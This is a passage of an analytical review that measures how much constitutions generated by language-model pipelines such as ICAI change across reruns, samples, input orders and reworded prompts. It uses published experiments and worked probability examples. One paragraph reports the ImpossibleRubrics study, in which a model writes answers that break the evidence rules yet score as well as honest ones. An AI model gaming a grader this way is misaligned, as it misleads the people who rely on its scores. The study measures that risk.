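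The next source of chance is k-means, whose clusters depend on where it places its first centres. Suppose there are four invented candidates: "is polite", "uses polite wording", "is brief" and "uses brief wording". Their vectors form a rectangle, with the two topics three units apart and the two phrasings one unit apart, and the algorithm makes two clusters, starting from two of the candidates at random. Four of the six possible starting pairs lead to one cluster about politeness and one about brevity. But if it starts from the two politeness candidates or the two brevity candidates, it groups "is polite" with "is brief" and "uses polite wording" with "uses brief wording". Moving the centres doesn't change these groups, so the algorithm stops there. Step 3 then draws one candidate from each mixed cluster, and half the time both draws are about the same topic and the other topic is lost. Many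 k-means programs try several starting points and keep the tightest clusters, which makes this outcome rarer.

Even when the clusters are good, a randomly drawn principle can represent its cluster poorly. Suppose five clusters matter, and a random draw from each represents the cluster well 80% of the time. All five draws succeed in only $0.8^5 \approx 33\%$ of runs. For any one cluster, two runs both succeed 64% of the time. If bad draws never match anything, the two runs therefore share 3.2 of the five principles on average, a Jaccard overlap of about 0.47.

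An idea that fills more than one cluster is much more likely to survive. If each of the five ideas fills two clusters, an idea is lost only when both of its draws fail, which happens 4% of the time, and all five survive in 82% of runs.

When Henneking and Beger (2025) ran ICAI for *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, many of the principles were too closely tied to the pairs that had produced them. One was to choose the response that "engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq", a hot sauce. They object that ICAI never improves a principle after Step 1 and can only discard it. The random draw can therefore keep a weak principle over a better one from the same cluster, and the pipeline has to draft many candidates to get stable results.

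Step 5 partly answers this objection. It would normally drop the hot-sauce principle, which surely applies to less than 10% of the pairs, but it can't restore a better candidate that wasn't drawn. On very small datasets the filter does little even against the bad candidate, since one relevant pair out of nine is 11%, which is above the cutoff.

Henneking and Beger argue from the design and from examples but don't measure how often a bad draw changes the final list. Findeis and colleagues provide indirect evidence from an experiment that removed the clustering and the draw, so that every candidate went forward to the vote. If the draw were the main source of variation, accuracy should have varied less from seed to seed. On their three synthetic datasets, the standard deviation went from 8.4 to 17.0 points, from 6.9 to 8.8, and from 9.8 to 8.3. Six seeds are too few for these differences to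 be reliable, but there is no sign that removing the draw helped. One possible reason is that without clustering, near-copies of one idea can fill all five places.

### Votes and the cutoff

The annotator's votes in Step 4 vary too. Its prompt requires a vote on every rule even if it is unsure, which probably adds some guesses. If all votes were equally likely to vary, the 80.5% self-agreement that Clifford and colleagues measured would mean that each vote differs from the model's usual one about 11% of the time.

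That is enough to reorder principles on a small dataset. Suppose two candidates each apply to 20 pairs. On the annotator's usual votes, one gets 14 right and 6 wrong, for a score of +8, and the other gets 13 right and 7 wrong, for +6. With 11% noise, the second candidate finishes ahead about a third of the time, if a coin flip settles ties. With 500 relevant pairs and the same proportions, that share falls to about 2%. Since version 0.4.2, the software that Findeis and colleagues maintain has repeated the votes with several seeds by default, which roughly triples the number of model calls.

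The cutoff at *n* principles makes small differences in score matter more. If these two candidates compete for fifth place in a list of five, about a third of reruns will have a different fifth principle, even though the evidence for both hardly changes.

Findeis and colleagues varied *n* on their dataset of arbitrary tastes, which has three underlying rules. Average accuracy over six seeds was 52% with one principle, 75% with three, 87% with five and 90% with ten. Accuracy varied most between runs at *n* = 3, from 63% to 100%. With only three principles for three rules, a single duplicate leaves one rule out. *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence* (Findeis, 2026), a doctoral thesis with a newer version of the ICAI paper, describes *n* as possibly the most important setting for stability. That remark is about how settings affect performance, but the results for *n* =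 3 suggest that it also applies to reruns.

The votes are noisy, but they seem to remove more variation than they add. When Findeis and colleagues left out Steps 4 and 5, the standard deviation of accuracy rose on all three synthetic datasets, from 8.4 to 13.6 points, from 6.9 to 30.9, and from 9.8 to 18.3. The vote can start from many different sets of candidates, and it tends to pick the ones that fit the data.

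The software from Findeis and colleagues saves each run's candidates, clusters, drawn principles, votes and final constitution in separate files, so it should be possible to see where any two runs diverge. If two runs have similar candidates but different drawn principles, the clustering or the draw caused the difference. If an idea reaches the vote in both runs but appears in only one final constitution, the votes or the cutoff caused it.

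### Two groups in the PRISM data

For each dataset, Findeis and colleagues ran the pipeline with six seeds and printed the constitutions with the highest, median and lowest accuracy. In the AlpacaEval runs, the data changed with the seed, so those runs are not reruns with nothing changed. The clearest contrast is between two groups of people in PRISM, which also recorded people's choices between answers from different models.

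Group A were people from one region who ranked the model Mistral-7b unusually high, and their data were 30 pairs in which they had preferred its answer. Group B were people from another region who ranked Llama-2-7b unusually low, and their data were 80 pairs in which they had rejected its answer. The researchers then used the pipeline to look for principles that would explain these choices.

All three of Group A's constitutions contain "is concise and to the point" and "avoids redundancy and repetition", word for word. All three also rule out unrelated or irrelevant information. Only one principle, a preference for general advice over personal anecdotes, has no counterpart in the other lists. It appears in the lowest-scoring constitution.

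Group B's constitutions loosely share a preference for detail. The best includes a principle favouring "more detailed descriptions", the median one favouring "more detailed steps" and the worst one favouring "more actionable steps". Most of the other principles appear only once. The best includes a preference for answers that don't pretend to have human emotions, the median for an emphasis on "freshness and deliciousness", and the worst for mindfulness and a broader cultural context. One specific principle, about mentioning advanced technology and knowledge, appears in both the best and the worst. Depending on the seed, a researcher who ran the pipeline once might report that Group B cares about cultural context or about the taste and freshness of food.

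To make each pair in Group A, Findeis and colleagues chose one of three rejected answers at random, but they do not report whether they repeated this choice for each seed. If they did, the agreement is more impressive, because the principles recurred even though the pairs had changed. Group B involved no random choice, since the rejected answer always came from Llama-2-7b.

The table below compares these and the other printed constitutions, with principles matched one to one by hand. Two principles match if they require the same trait, even in different words. Other readers might count one match more or fewer in places. An automated judge might not do better. When Henneking and Beger had a language model compare a constitution with itself, the average similarity was only 5.8 out of 10, perhaps partly because of differences in format.

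| Data | Principles per list | Matches: best–median, best–worst, median–worst | Average Jaccard | Accuracy over six seeds | Average accuracy without a constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM Group A | 5 | 5, 4, 4 | 0.78 | 73–83% | 58% |
| PRISM Group B | 5 | 1, 2, 1 | 0.16 | 55–68% | 57% |
| Chatbot Arena User A | 3 | 1, 0, 2 | 0.23 | 92–100% | 83% |
| Chatbot Arena User B | 3 | 1, 2, 2 | 0.40 | 89–100% | 89% |
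| Synthetic: truthful, helpful, polite | 5 | 4, 4, 4 | 0.67 | 83–100% | 100% |
| Synthetic: the same, labels reversed | 5 | 3, 3, 3 | 0.43 | 73–100% | 0% |
| Synthetic: arbitrary tastes | 5 | 3, 3, 2 | 0.37 | 73–97% | 38% |

The gap between the two PRISM groups doesn't depend on lenient matching. If near-matches such as "more detailed steps" and "more actionable steps" no longer count, Group A's average falls to about 0.59 and Group B's to 0.04.

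### Individual users and synthetic data

Findeis and colleagues also made constitutions of three principles for two users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models. The reported percentages imply that User A made 12 choices and User B made 9.

The principles in User A's best constitution are to avoid anachronisms, leave out "unrelated commentary on exercise perceptions" and give context about the word "plagiarism". Those in the worst are to explain clearly and accurately, explain a pun directly, and refer to specific scenes or characters. The two constitutions have no principle in common. The median, like the worst, has a general principle about explanation and one about the pun. It also has one about the historical timeline of the Beatles, which may express the same idea as the best constitution's principle about anachronisms.

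These principles resemble the hot-sauce example, but here the researchers had asked for them. In their Chatbot Arena prompt, they told the generator model to suggest rules specific to the samples and avoid generic ones. They used the same prompting set-up for PRISM, so Group A's general preference for concise answers appeared despite that instruction.

User B's constitutions are more alike. All three begin with "avoids abrupt or incomplete endings", two list a more definite end to the story, and two list a stronger emotional effect.

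For both users, "best" and "worst" mean very little. The reported averages and ranges imply that five of User A's six runs reproduced 11 of the 12 choices and the sixth reproduced all 12. For User B, three runs reproduced eight of the nine choices and three reproduced all nine. Without a constitution, the judge already got 10 of User A's choices and eight of User B's right. Only one or two choices were left to distinguish good principles from bad ones, so many different lists of principles could score equally well.

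The original rules behind synthetic data are known, so it is also possible to check which of them appear in the generated constitutions. Findeis and colleagues used the older model GPT-3.5-Turbo for these runs, with ten pairs per rule. When the rules were to prefer truthful, helpful and polite answers, all three printed constitutions contained rules for accurate information and a positive tone. They differed mostly in wording.

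Reversing the labels made the results less complete. The pipeline should have found that the preferred answers were false, useless and rude. All three constitutions cover the rude tone, but only the best one mentions inaccurate information. Four of the median constitution's five principles are about a lack of warmth or willingness to help, and the fifth is about preferring a more casual style. Yet no run scored below 73%. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few principles opposed to a model's usual preferences may put it into an "opposite persona", so that it makes contrary choices even in cases the principles don't cover. If so, a constitution that omits a rule can still reproduce many of the choices that followed from it.

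The dataset of arbitrary tastes had rules about pets, ice cream and the colour of a T-shirt. The preferences for cats and lemon ice cream appear in all three constitutions, although the ice cream rule is worded differently each time: "Lemon Ice Cream", "a citrus flavor option" and "a tangy treat".

The best and median constitutions both favour blue over green, and they are probably right, although Findeis and colleagues describe the colour rule as "prefer green over blue". The best constitution has two principles in favour of blue and reproduces 29 of the 30 preferences, which would be almost impossible if the ten colour pairs favoured green. The order of options in the prompts that generated the data also suggests that blue was preferred. The prompts list cat and dog, lemon and raspberry, and blue and green, and the preferred option comes first in the other two pairs. The thesis by Findeis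 repeats the "green over blue" description, so readers who rely on it could mistake a correct principle for an error that recurs from run to run.

### Why some principles recur

The results for the two PRISM groups suggest that runs consistently recover a strong, simple pattern in the data but vary more when the patterns are weak or mixed. The accuracy scores support this. Group A's constitutions raised average accuracy from 58% to 77%, so they had captured something that separated the preferred answers from the rejected ones. Group B's raised it only from 57% to 61%, and the worst run scored slightly below the judge with no constitution. Group B had more than twice as many pairs, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the difference.

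How the researchers chose the pairs may explain part of it. Every preferred answer in Group A's data came from the same model, so any tendency of that model, such as brevity, would appear repeatedly in the preferred answers. Group B's preferred answers came from many models and may have had little in common except that none were written by Llama-2-7b.

Each source of chance also affects a strong pattern less. Many pairs produce similar candidates for it, so the idea can still get in if the draw from one cluster misses it. Group A's best and median constitutions show this redundancy, with three principles each about being concise. A strong pattern wins the vote by a wide margin, so a few changed votes don't push it below the cutoff. A weak pattern may appear in one cluster and finish close to its rivals in the vote. Findeis and colleagues similarly expect a more prominent bias in preference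 data to enter the constitution more reliably.

Another of their experiments fits this explanation. They used three seeds to generate constitutions from 100 pairs in which people had chosen the less harmful answer. All of these constitutions included a principle against promoting illegal actions. Constitutions generated from a separate set of choices about helpfulness often, but not always, focused on a helpful tone and engaging the user.

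Some of the contrast between the PRISM groups could still come from the measurement, because Group A's principles are more general and so match more easily. The synthetic runs also used a different model from the others, so the datasets differ in more than the strength of the pattern.

The small number of runs is a bigger limitation. If a principle appears in all three of three randomly chosen runs, the 95% interval for its true recurrence rate is 29% to 100%. But the researchers picked these three by accuracy and left the other three constitutions for each dataset out of the appendix. More runs would be cheap, at least on small datasets. Findeis and colleagues put the cost of one synthetic run at about five cents, so 30 reruns would cost about $1.50.

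## Changing the sample or order of the source material

An experimenter can draw a different sample, such as another 65 preference pairs from the same dataset, or keep the same items and change the order in which the pipeline reads them or which ones share a prompt. Some principles can reasonably change with a new sample because it contains new information. Rearranging the same items adds no information, so any change beyond the noise floor comes from the pipeline itself.

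### Drawing a different sample

The AlpacaEval experiment by Findeis and colleagues comes closest to a sampling test, though they designed it to measure accuracy on unseen pairs. Four people had labelled each of the dataset's 648 pairs, and the researchers used the majority label, breaking ties at random. For each of six seeds, they report drawing 65 pairs to generate a constitution and another 65 to test it. Two training sets drawn this way share only six or seven pairs on average.

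Three of the six constitutions include principles favouring verbose or redundant answers. "Includes redundant information" is the first principle in both the best and the median constitution, and the median one also has "is overly verbose and repetitive". The worst one has principles favouring a neutral tone, correct spelling and a sense of personal experience, among other things, but none favouring verbosity or redundancy. The three printed constitutions have an average Jaccard overlap of about 0.17 when matched by hand in the same way as the PRISM lists.

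Findeis and colleagues also mention one constitution that favours concise answers, which they interpret as a sign that many pairs go against the general preference for longer answers. They don't say which constitution this is. None of the three constitutions printed for the original labels has such a principle. One printed for the reversed labels does ("lists key takeaways clearly and concisely"), but a preference for brevity is expected when the labels are reversed. So it isn't certain that two samples with the same labels led to opposite advice.

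A different sample could easily reverse a principle. In their separate study of biases, Findeis and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini apply a fixed set of principles to all 648 pairs. "Is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" applied to 80% of them and agreed with the human choice in 52% of those. A random sample of 65 pairs would contain about 52 relevant ones, giving the principle an expected score (correct minus incorrect) of about +2, with a standard deviation of about 7. Roughly 62% of samples would therefore favor length, and the other 38% would favor brevity.

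The same study casts doubt on the principle at the top of the two printed lists. "Contains redundant information" applied to only 47 of the 648 pairs and was right on 21 of them. A sample of 65 would contain about five such pairs, but ICAI's relevance filter requires seven. The principle may have passed partly because the samples happened to contain more of these pairs, and GPT-4o, which generated the constitutions, may also have applied the idea more widely than GPT-4o-mini did.

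The results with reversed labels also suggest that chance plays a part. Reversing the labels should produce opposite principles, yet two of the constitutions for the original labels and one for the reversed labels favor consistency in classification tasks. Small samples make this possible, because a candidate principle that applies to seven pairs and does no better than a coin flip will still get at least five of them right 23% of the time.

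### Why the AlpacaEval runs don't isolate sampling

Both the pairs and every source of chance in a plain rerun, including the random cluster draws, varied between seeds, and the printed lists don't show what caused a given difference. Reruns on PRISM's Group B used the same 80 pairs every time and still had an average overlap of only 0.16, so the AlpacaEval overlap of 0.17 can be explained without a sampling effect. To separate the effect of sampling from rerun noise, an experimenter would run the pipeline several times on each of several samples and measure how much more the results disagree between samples than between reruns on the same sample.

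The samples may not have differed as much as the description implies. Without a constitution, GPT-4o matched 46 to 48 of the 65 original test labels in every seed. If each seed had its own random test set, that count should have had a standard deviation of three or four pairs, and a range this narrow would occur less than 1% of the time. Findeis and colleagues probably ran this baseline on the same test pairs each time. If the training pairs were also the same, the six constitutions came from plain reruns and contain no information about the effect of changing the sample.

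### How a new sample reorders the principles

Sampling must have some effect, because ICAI ranks principles by their scores on the pairs it was given. Suppose two principles each apply to 20 pairs, and across the population of pairs one is right 65% of the time and the other 60%. Their expected scores are 13 − 7 = 6 and 12 − 8 = 4. If their errors are independent, the weaker principle ranks higher in about 37% of samples, which includes the 31% in which it scores higher and half of the 12% that end in a tie. This calculation assumes an annotator that never changes its votes, so any noise in the votes would be an additional source of variation.

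For *r* relevant pairs and true accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂, the chance of a swap is approximately

$$P(\text{swap})\approx\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt{r}\,(a_1-a_2)}{\sqrt{a_1(1-a_1)+a_2(1-a_2)}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The square root makes progress slow. With 100 relevant pairs the two principles still swap in 23% of samples, and it takes about 500 to bring the figure down to 5%. If each principle applies to 20 pairs in every 65, that means a sample of about 1,600 pairs, or two and a half times the whole of AlpacaEval.

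The independence assumption is reasonable for principles about unrelated things, such as format and tone, that mostly apply to different pairs. But when two principles apply to the same pairs and usually agree, only the pairs where they disagree can change the gap between them. If the weaker principle is wrong wherever the stronger one is, and on a few other pairs as well, it can never rank above the stronger one. As with noisy votes, a swap in rank changes the constitution's content only if it happens at the cutoff.

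Sampling also affects which candidates qualify. A principle that applies to exactly 10% of the full dataset will pass ICAI's 10% relevance filter in only about half of all samples of 65. ICAI is also unlikely to generate a very narrow candidate unless the sample includes the pair that inspires it.

In an extreme example of such narrow principles, Clifford and colleagues ran ICAI on AlpacaEval with DeepSeek v3.1, and their greedy rule selected 30 principles using 520 training pairs. The median selected principle applied to about two of those pairs, and was right every time, but applied to none of the 128 test pairs. Another 520 pairs from the same source would almost certainly have produced different principles of this kind. This median coverage was the lowest among their 18 combinations of dataset and model, but most of the others were also below 10%.

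Larger samples should make runs more consistent, and one result suggests that they do. On the reversed AlpacaEval labels, accuracy ranged from 54% to 72% across six seeds when Findeis and colleagues used 65 training pairs, and from 60% to 63% when they used 324. However, the test set also grew from 65 to 324 pairs, which makes accuracy less noisy regardless of the constitutions. The larger training samples were also random halves of the dataset, so any two shared about half their pairs, much more than the smaller samples did. The experiment measured only accuracy, and Findeis and colleagues did not print the constitutions from the larger samples.

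### Which pipelines are exposed to order

The order of the source data has little effect on ICAI before the clustering step, because the generator model receives one pair at a time. Order can matter during clustering, because a program may use positions in the list of candidates to pick the starting centres for k-means or the representative of each cluster. In Step 4 the annotator votes on several principles in one reply, and Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that one answer can influence the next. They expect this effect to be weaker for comparisons between two texts than for other kinds of label.

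Clifford and colleagues swapped the two answers within pairs and flipped the votes to match, which reduces any tendency to favour whichever answer comes first.

Some researchers who analyse interviews use the same protection. In *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026), a language model labels each interview segment with no memory of earlier ones. The variety of labels was broadly similar to that of human coders, although labelling segments separately could have produced many near-duplicates.

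Pipelines lack this protection if they put many documents into one prompt, group items, or revise a draft as they go. The method Bell and colleagues propose is only slightly exposed, at the step where a model summarises five candidates together.

### Putting several pairs in one prompt

To test grouping in ICAI, Findeis and colleagues randomly divided the preference pairs into groups of five, gave the generator model one group at a time and asked for ten principles. The table shows the average accuracy and standard deviation over six seeds.

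| Dataset | One pair per prompt | Five pairs per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic: arbitrary tastes | 86.7% ± 8.4 | 83.3% ± 11.2 |
| Synthetic: truthful, helpful, polite | 92.2% ± 6.9 | 98.3% ± 4.1 |
| Synthetic: the same, labels reversed | 84.4% ± 9.8 | 69.4% ± 19.8 |
| AlpacaEval, labels reversed | 66.4% ± 7.7 | 72.1% ± 2.0 |

Grouping raised accuracy on two datasets and lowered it on two, and the spread between seeds also rose in some cases and fell in others. Accuracy scores don't show whether the principles changed. The test also compares groups of five with single pairs, so it doesn't measure how much one random grouping differs from another.

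Regrouping the pairs could plausibly affect which principles are generated. With 30 pairs in groups of five, two pairs that share a prompt in one run have only a 14% chance of sharing one in the next. A model that reads five pairs at once will probably base its principles on what they have in common. Three pairs about pets in the same group make a principle about pets easy to find, but a single pet pair grouped with four about ice cream and T-shirts may yield no principle.

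### Order effects in long prompts

No published study appears to have tested source order directly by giving a constitution-generating system the same material in several orders and comparing the principles. *Who Writes the Codebook?* (Tamme, Hantel and Schepers, 2026), a careful audit of a related task, did not vary the order either. In that study, eight models wrote codebooks, which are lists of categories for sorting interview material. For each of six themes, every model wrote one codebook from the same 15 interviews, though the largest theme had 205 to choose from. This design is good for comparing models, but it can't show whether another 15 interviews, or the same 15 in reverse order, would have produced other categories.

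The closest recent evidence comes from summarisation. For *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, Ma (2025) assembled 40 sets of three news articles about abortion: one supporting abortion rights, one opposing them and one neutral. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised each set in all six possible orders, with instructions to represent all sides fairly. Ma then measured how close each summary was to each article.

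Summaries were most similar to whichever article came first, as measured by BERTScore, which compares meaning using word embeddings. This held for all three stances, and the second and third positions did not differ detectably. The effect was modest: position explained about 4% to 7% of the variation in similarity. Position had no significant effect on two other measures, shared wording and factual consistency, after correction for multiple tests.

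Reading hundreds of public statements at once is harder than summarising three articles. *The Order Effect* (2025), a study of several language tasks, found that shuffling the input almost always lowered accuracy and that longer inputs were more vulnerable. Ma also cites two earlier results. Liu and colleagues found in 2023 that models answered questions best when the relevant passage was near the start or end of a long prompt, and worst when it was in the middle. Olabisi and Agrawal found in 2024 that when tweets were ordered by dialect, summaries could favour the group that came first. Sorting public statements by region or submission date could plausibly give some participants more influence over a constitution in the same way.

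### Path dependence in iterative drafting

Order also matters when a pipeline builds its list step by step, because the principles it has already written affect how it treats later items. Suppose the source material includes two public comments, "Keep answers short" and "Don't lecture me". If the model reads "Keep answers short" first, it may write one principle about brevity and decide that this also covers the complaint about lecturing. If it reads "Don't lecture me" first, it may write a principle against moralising, which doesn't cover length, and then add a second about brevity.

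*TopicGPT* (Pham, Hoyle and colleagues, 2023) contains the closest thing to a direct test, though on topics rather than principles. GPT-4 read 1,000 summaries of US Congress bills one by one, along with the list of topics so far, and either assigned each bill to an existing topic or added a new one. A cheaper model then used the finished list to sort about 15,000 other bills. The table compares how a default run and three other runs sorted these bills. Purity measures how well the groups from two runs match, and the adjusted Rand index measures whether the runs put the same bills together, corrected for chance. Both have a maximum of 1.

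| Change from the default run | Number of topics | Purity | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (rerun) | 79 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Same bills, shuffled | 118 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Different sample of bills | 73 | 0.67 | 0.61 |

Pham and colleagues call the method stable because an older statistical topic model had an average purity of only 0.64 between its own reruns. The method looks less stable when compared with its own noise floor. Shuffling the bills changed the result almost as much as replacing them did. A new sample also has a new order, so order alone might account for most of the difference in the bottom row.

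Each row comes from a single run. The model ran at a temperature of zero, so the rerun may have agreed so well mainly because it repeated nearly the same steps. Two changes to the prompt also lowered purity to 0.69. Perhaps any small change leads the pipeline to a different list of topics, and these lists differ from each other by about the same amount. Part of the gap may also come from the number of topics, since splitting one topic into two lowers agreement even when the two lists are compatible. Pham and colleagues' optional step of merging duplicates and dropping rare topics might bring the lists closer together, but these comparisons used the lists from before that step.

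Accuracy barely changed. Purity, measured against topics assigned by people, was 0.57 in the default run, 0.55 after shuffling and 0.57 with the new sample. Someone who checked only that score would have missed the effect of order.

Other systems build lists in similar ways. In *Iterative Topic Taxonomy Induction with LLMs* (2025), a model labels clusters of election advertisements one at a time, and adds a topic only if it judges that no earlier one fits. It processes the clusters in order of their identification numbers, which are arbitrary. Fixing the order makes the result easier to repeat, but the result still depends on that order. The system in *How Far Have LLMs Come Toward Automated SATD Taxonomy Construction?* (2025) classifies comments in which programmers admit to taking shortcuts. It works in batches and merges each batch's categories with the earlier ones. It represents each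 earlier category to the model with up to three randomly chosen examples, so chance affects which earlier comments the model sees again as well as which new ones it sees next.

*Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "constitution" to mean a list of strategies for editing prompts to change a model's behaviour. In each round, the program shuffles the training examples, divides them into batches and has a language model write one revision of the current constitution for each batch. It keeps the revision that scores best on separate validation data and starts the next round from it. This should remove bad revisions, but a useful strategy that appears only in rejected revisions is also lost unless a later batch leads the model to it again. The shuffle can therefore affect the final list even though every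 round uses all the examples.

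## Rewording the generation prompt

Two people who set up the same pipeline would probably word the request for principles differently. If both requests ask for the same thing, the resulting constitutions should differ no more than those from two runs of the same prompt, and any further difference is instability. The constitutions should differ when the requests ask for different things.

Findeis and colleagues print their generation prompts. The neutral one includes the question "why do you think the annotator selected the given sample over the other sample?" This could be reworded as "What best explains why the annotator preferred this sample to the other?" without changing any of the requirements for the number, length and form of the rules. A smaller change would correct "suggest as rule" to "suggest a rule". Neither change is a reason for the model to propose different principles.

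The prompt for the Chatbot Arena users changes the instruction. It calls for rules "specific to the shown samples, not general or generic rules", and it lists "select the more useful sample" among the rules to avoid, though that rule would be an acceptable, if dull, reply to the neutral prompt. The other default prompt also changes the instruction, by presenting the selection as a search for bad samples. Different debate settings in a simulated assembly like Ricaud and Galushko's change it too.

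Rewording the prompt tests stability only if the meaning stays the same, because changing the instruction tests whether the pipeline responds to what its users ask for. A good pipeline needs to be both stable and responsive, since one that ignored its prompt altogether would pass every paraphrase test.

Clifford and colleagues changed the generation prompt but still call the method ICAI, so the change is easy to overlook. They tell the model to generalise beyond the pair, make each principle conceptually distinct and use up to 20 words. Their constitutions still contain very narrow principles, such as "avoids mentioning previous recipe failures". The model may not have followed the instruction to generalise, or their greedy selection rule, which picks principles that correct the remaining errors, may have favoured narrow candidates. Comparing their lists with those of Findeis and colleagues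 can't show how stable ICAI is, because the instructions, some of the models and the selection rule all differ.

### Dropping one of the two default prompts

Findeis and colleagues tested one change to the prompts, keeping the neutral prompt and dropping the one about bad samples. The table gives the average agreement with the original preferences and its standard deviation over six seeds.

| Dataset | Both prompts | Neutral prompt only |
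|---|---|---|
| Synthetic: arbitrary tastes | 86.7% ± 8.4 | 82.2% ± 4.6 |
| Synthetic: truthful, helpful, polite | 92.2% ± 6.9 | 89.4% ± 11.6 |
| Synthetic: the same, labels reversed | 84.4% ± 9.8 | 62.8% ± 31.0 |
| AlpacaEval, labels reversed | 66.4% ± 7.7 | 65.9% ± 2.8 |

The large drop is on the synthetic pairs with reversed labels, where the preferred answers are false, useless or rude. (The paper's main text places the largest drop on the version with the original labels, but this contradicts the appendix and the numbers.) The spread more than tripled. At least one run with the neutral prompt alone must have scored 40% or less, because otherwise one of the six scores would have to exceed 100% to produce that average and spread. With both prompts, the worst run scored 73%.

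Findeis and colleagues attribute this to GPT-3.5-Turbo, the generator on the synthetic data, which has trouble proposing both good and bad traits from a single prompt. When the prompt doesn't hint that the chosen answer is bad, the model may explain the choice of a rude answer by a good trait, such as directness. A principle about rudeness can't win the vote if the generator never proposed it. If only a few candidates name the bad traits, whether one of them survives the draw depends on chance, which would account for the wide spread.

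The AlpacaEval test also used reversed labels, but the average barely changed and the spread shrank. The generator in that test was GPT-4o, which may need less help naming bad traits, but the data were also different.

With six seeds, the drop itself is also somewhat uncertain. A Welch t-test on the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.15, so a 21.6-point gap could plausibly arise between two set-ups that are equally good on average.

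Besides changing the instruction, the experiment halved the number of calls to the generator by using one prompt instead of two. The paper's main text suggests that the model also proposed only one principle per call, so fewer candidates would have reached the clustering. Running the neutral prompt twice on each pair would have kept the number of calls constant.

It is also hard to tell from these scores which principles changed, and Findeis and colleagues don't print the constitutions from this experiment. The half-point difference on AlpacaEval could occur whether the five principles stayed the same or all changed, since quite different constitutions can fit the same data. A large fall in accuracy may also come from a small change in content. If a few principles are enough to make the judge go against its usual preferences on the reversed synthetic data, losing one of them could lower accuracy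 by dozens of points even if the other four stayed the same.

### Asking for more general principles

Henneking and Beger rewrote the generation prompt to get more general principles than the one about hot sauce. In the same revision, they replaced the random draw from each cluster with the candidate closest to the cluster's centre. They then measured how many held-out preferences a judge could reproduce from each pipeline's constitution. The judge saw every pair in both orders.

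| Data | Test pairs | Original ICAI | Revised prompt and draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic: answers rewritten to follow five known principles | 50 | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| UltraFeedback: pairs with clearly different ratings | 500 | 71.2% | 73.8% |
| Anthropic's harmlessness data, unmodified | 500 | 60.65% | 60.55% |

The first gain is one pair in 50 and the second is 13 in 500. Chance could easily produce gains this small between two constitutions of equal quality. On the synthetic data, a language model also rated how similar each constitution was to the five true principles. Both versions scored 5.0 out of 10, while the true list scored 5.8 when compared with itself.

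These numbers don't show whether the principles became more general. The share of pairs to which each principle applies would have been a more direct measure. Henneking and Beger don't print the new prompt or report how much these scores vary between reruns, and they changed the prompt and the way of choosing from a cluster at the same time. They could have separated the two changes by testing the old and new prompts with each way of choosing, which would have required four conditions but only two sets of generated candidates.

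A later change better isolates the effect of the prompt. Henneking and Beger added UltraFeedback's numerical rating for each answer to the revised prompt and left the rest of the pipeline unchanged. Accuracy rose from 73.8% to 76.8%. But the ratings are new information, so the result is evidence about whether the pipeline can use added information and doesn't show how paraphrasing the prompt would affect it.

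### Paraphrase studies of related tasks

Nobody appears to have paraphrased the generation prompt of a constitution pipeline and compared the resulting principles. The closest evidence is about using models to find themes in interviews. *Prompt Engineering for Large Language Model-assisted Inductive Thematic Analysis* (2025), a review of 12 studies, reports that even minor changes in wording can substantially alter the codes and themes. Three of the studies also reran identical prompts, which is necessary to separate the effect of wording from random variation between runs.

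In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) changed a prompt for generating rubrics by adding a request that the rubric reward faithful handling of the evidence. They measured how often another model could write an answer that broke the rules of evidence but scored at least as well as an honest one. This happened less often with all three generators, but only one of the declines was statistically significant, and only before any correction for multiple comparisons. They tried a single version of the request and acknowledge that they did not measure sensitivity to the prompt. Even with the prompt unchanged, when they drew six rubrics per task from Claude Opus 4.8, 27 of the 45 tasks had a mixture of exploitable and safe rubrics.

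Other researchers reword a later part of the process. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) describes testing the stability of scoring by paraphrasing a finished rubric. The most careful study, *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026), had a model write four rewordings of each judging prompt and applied these and the original to the same material. Five identical runs had a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.89. Across the rewordings, kappa averaged 0.40 in the paper's main table, though the paper gives 0.24 elsewhere. People who followed the same reworded instructions reached 0.80, but on a normalised scale that may not be directly comparable.

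Some of that fall may be appropriate, because rewording a prompt can change the question. In one example, the original question is whether a response is "understandable", and the reworded question is whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". A dense paragraph can be understandable without being easy to comprehend. Human raters gave the pairs of prompts an average score of 76 out of 100 for requiring the same task, so they evidently noticed some differences.

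The comparison also depends heavily on temperature. Subasic and colleagues kept it close to zero. At 0.7, repeated runs of identical prompts had a kappa of only 0.39, about as low as runs with reworded prompts. Anyone who tests paraphrases at an ordinary temperature but measures the noise floor near zero will mistake what is mostly noise for an effect of the wording.

Judgements of whether an answer is correct or supported by evidence changed less when the prompt was reworded than open-ended judgements did. This suggests that generating principles, which is more open-ended than any of these tasks, may be sensitive to rewording.

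### A paraphrase test for constitutions

A test of ICAI should change only the generation prompts. The annotator and the executor are judges, so rewording their prompts too would mix in the effect that Subasic and colleagues measured. Each version should reword both default generation prompts, because rewording only one would leave about half of the candidates unaffected.

The advice to try several paraphrases on part of the data goes back at least to *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024), and Barrie and colleagues turned it into a score, but both deal with fixed labels. Subasic and colleagues used four rewordings, while *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026), a study of text classification, used 20 equivalent prompts. The main reason to use more is that a few wordings may produce very different results from the rest. If one plausible wording in five leads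 to a clearly different constitution, a set of four will include no such wording 41% of the time, and a set of ten will include none 11% of the time.

Testing the original prompt and ten rewordings three times each takes 33 runs. At the prices Findeis and colleagues paid, those runs would cost under $2 on one of their synthetic datasets and about $73 on AlpacaEval.

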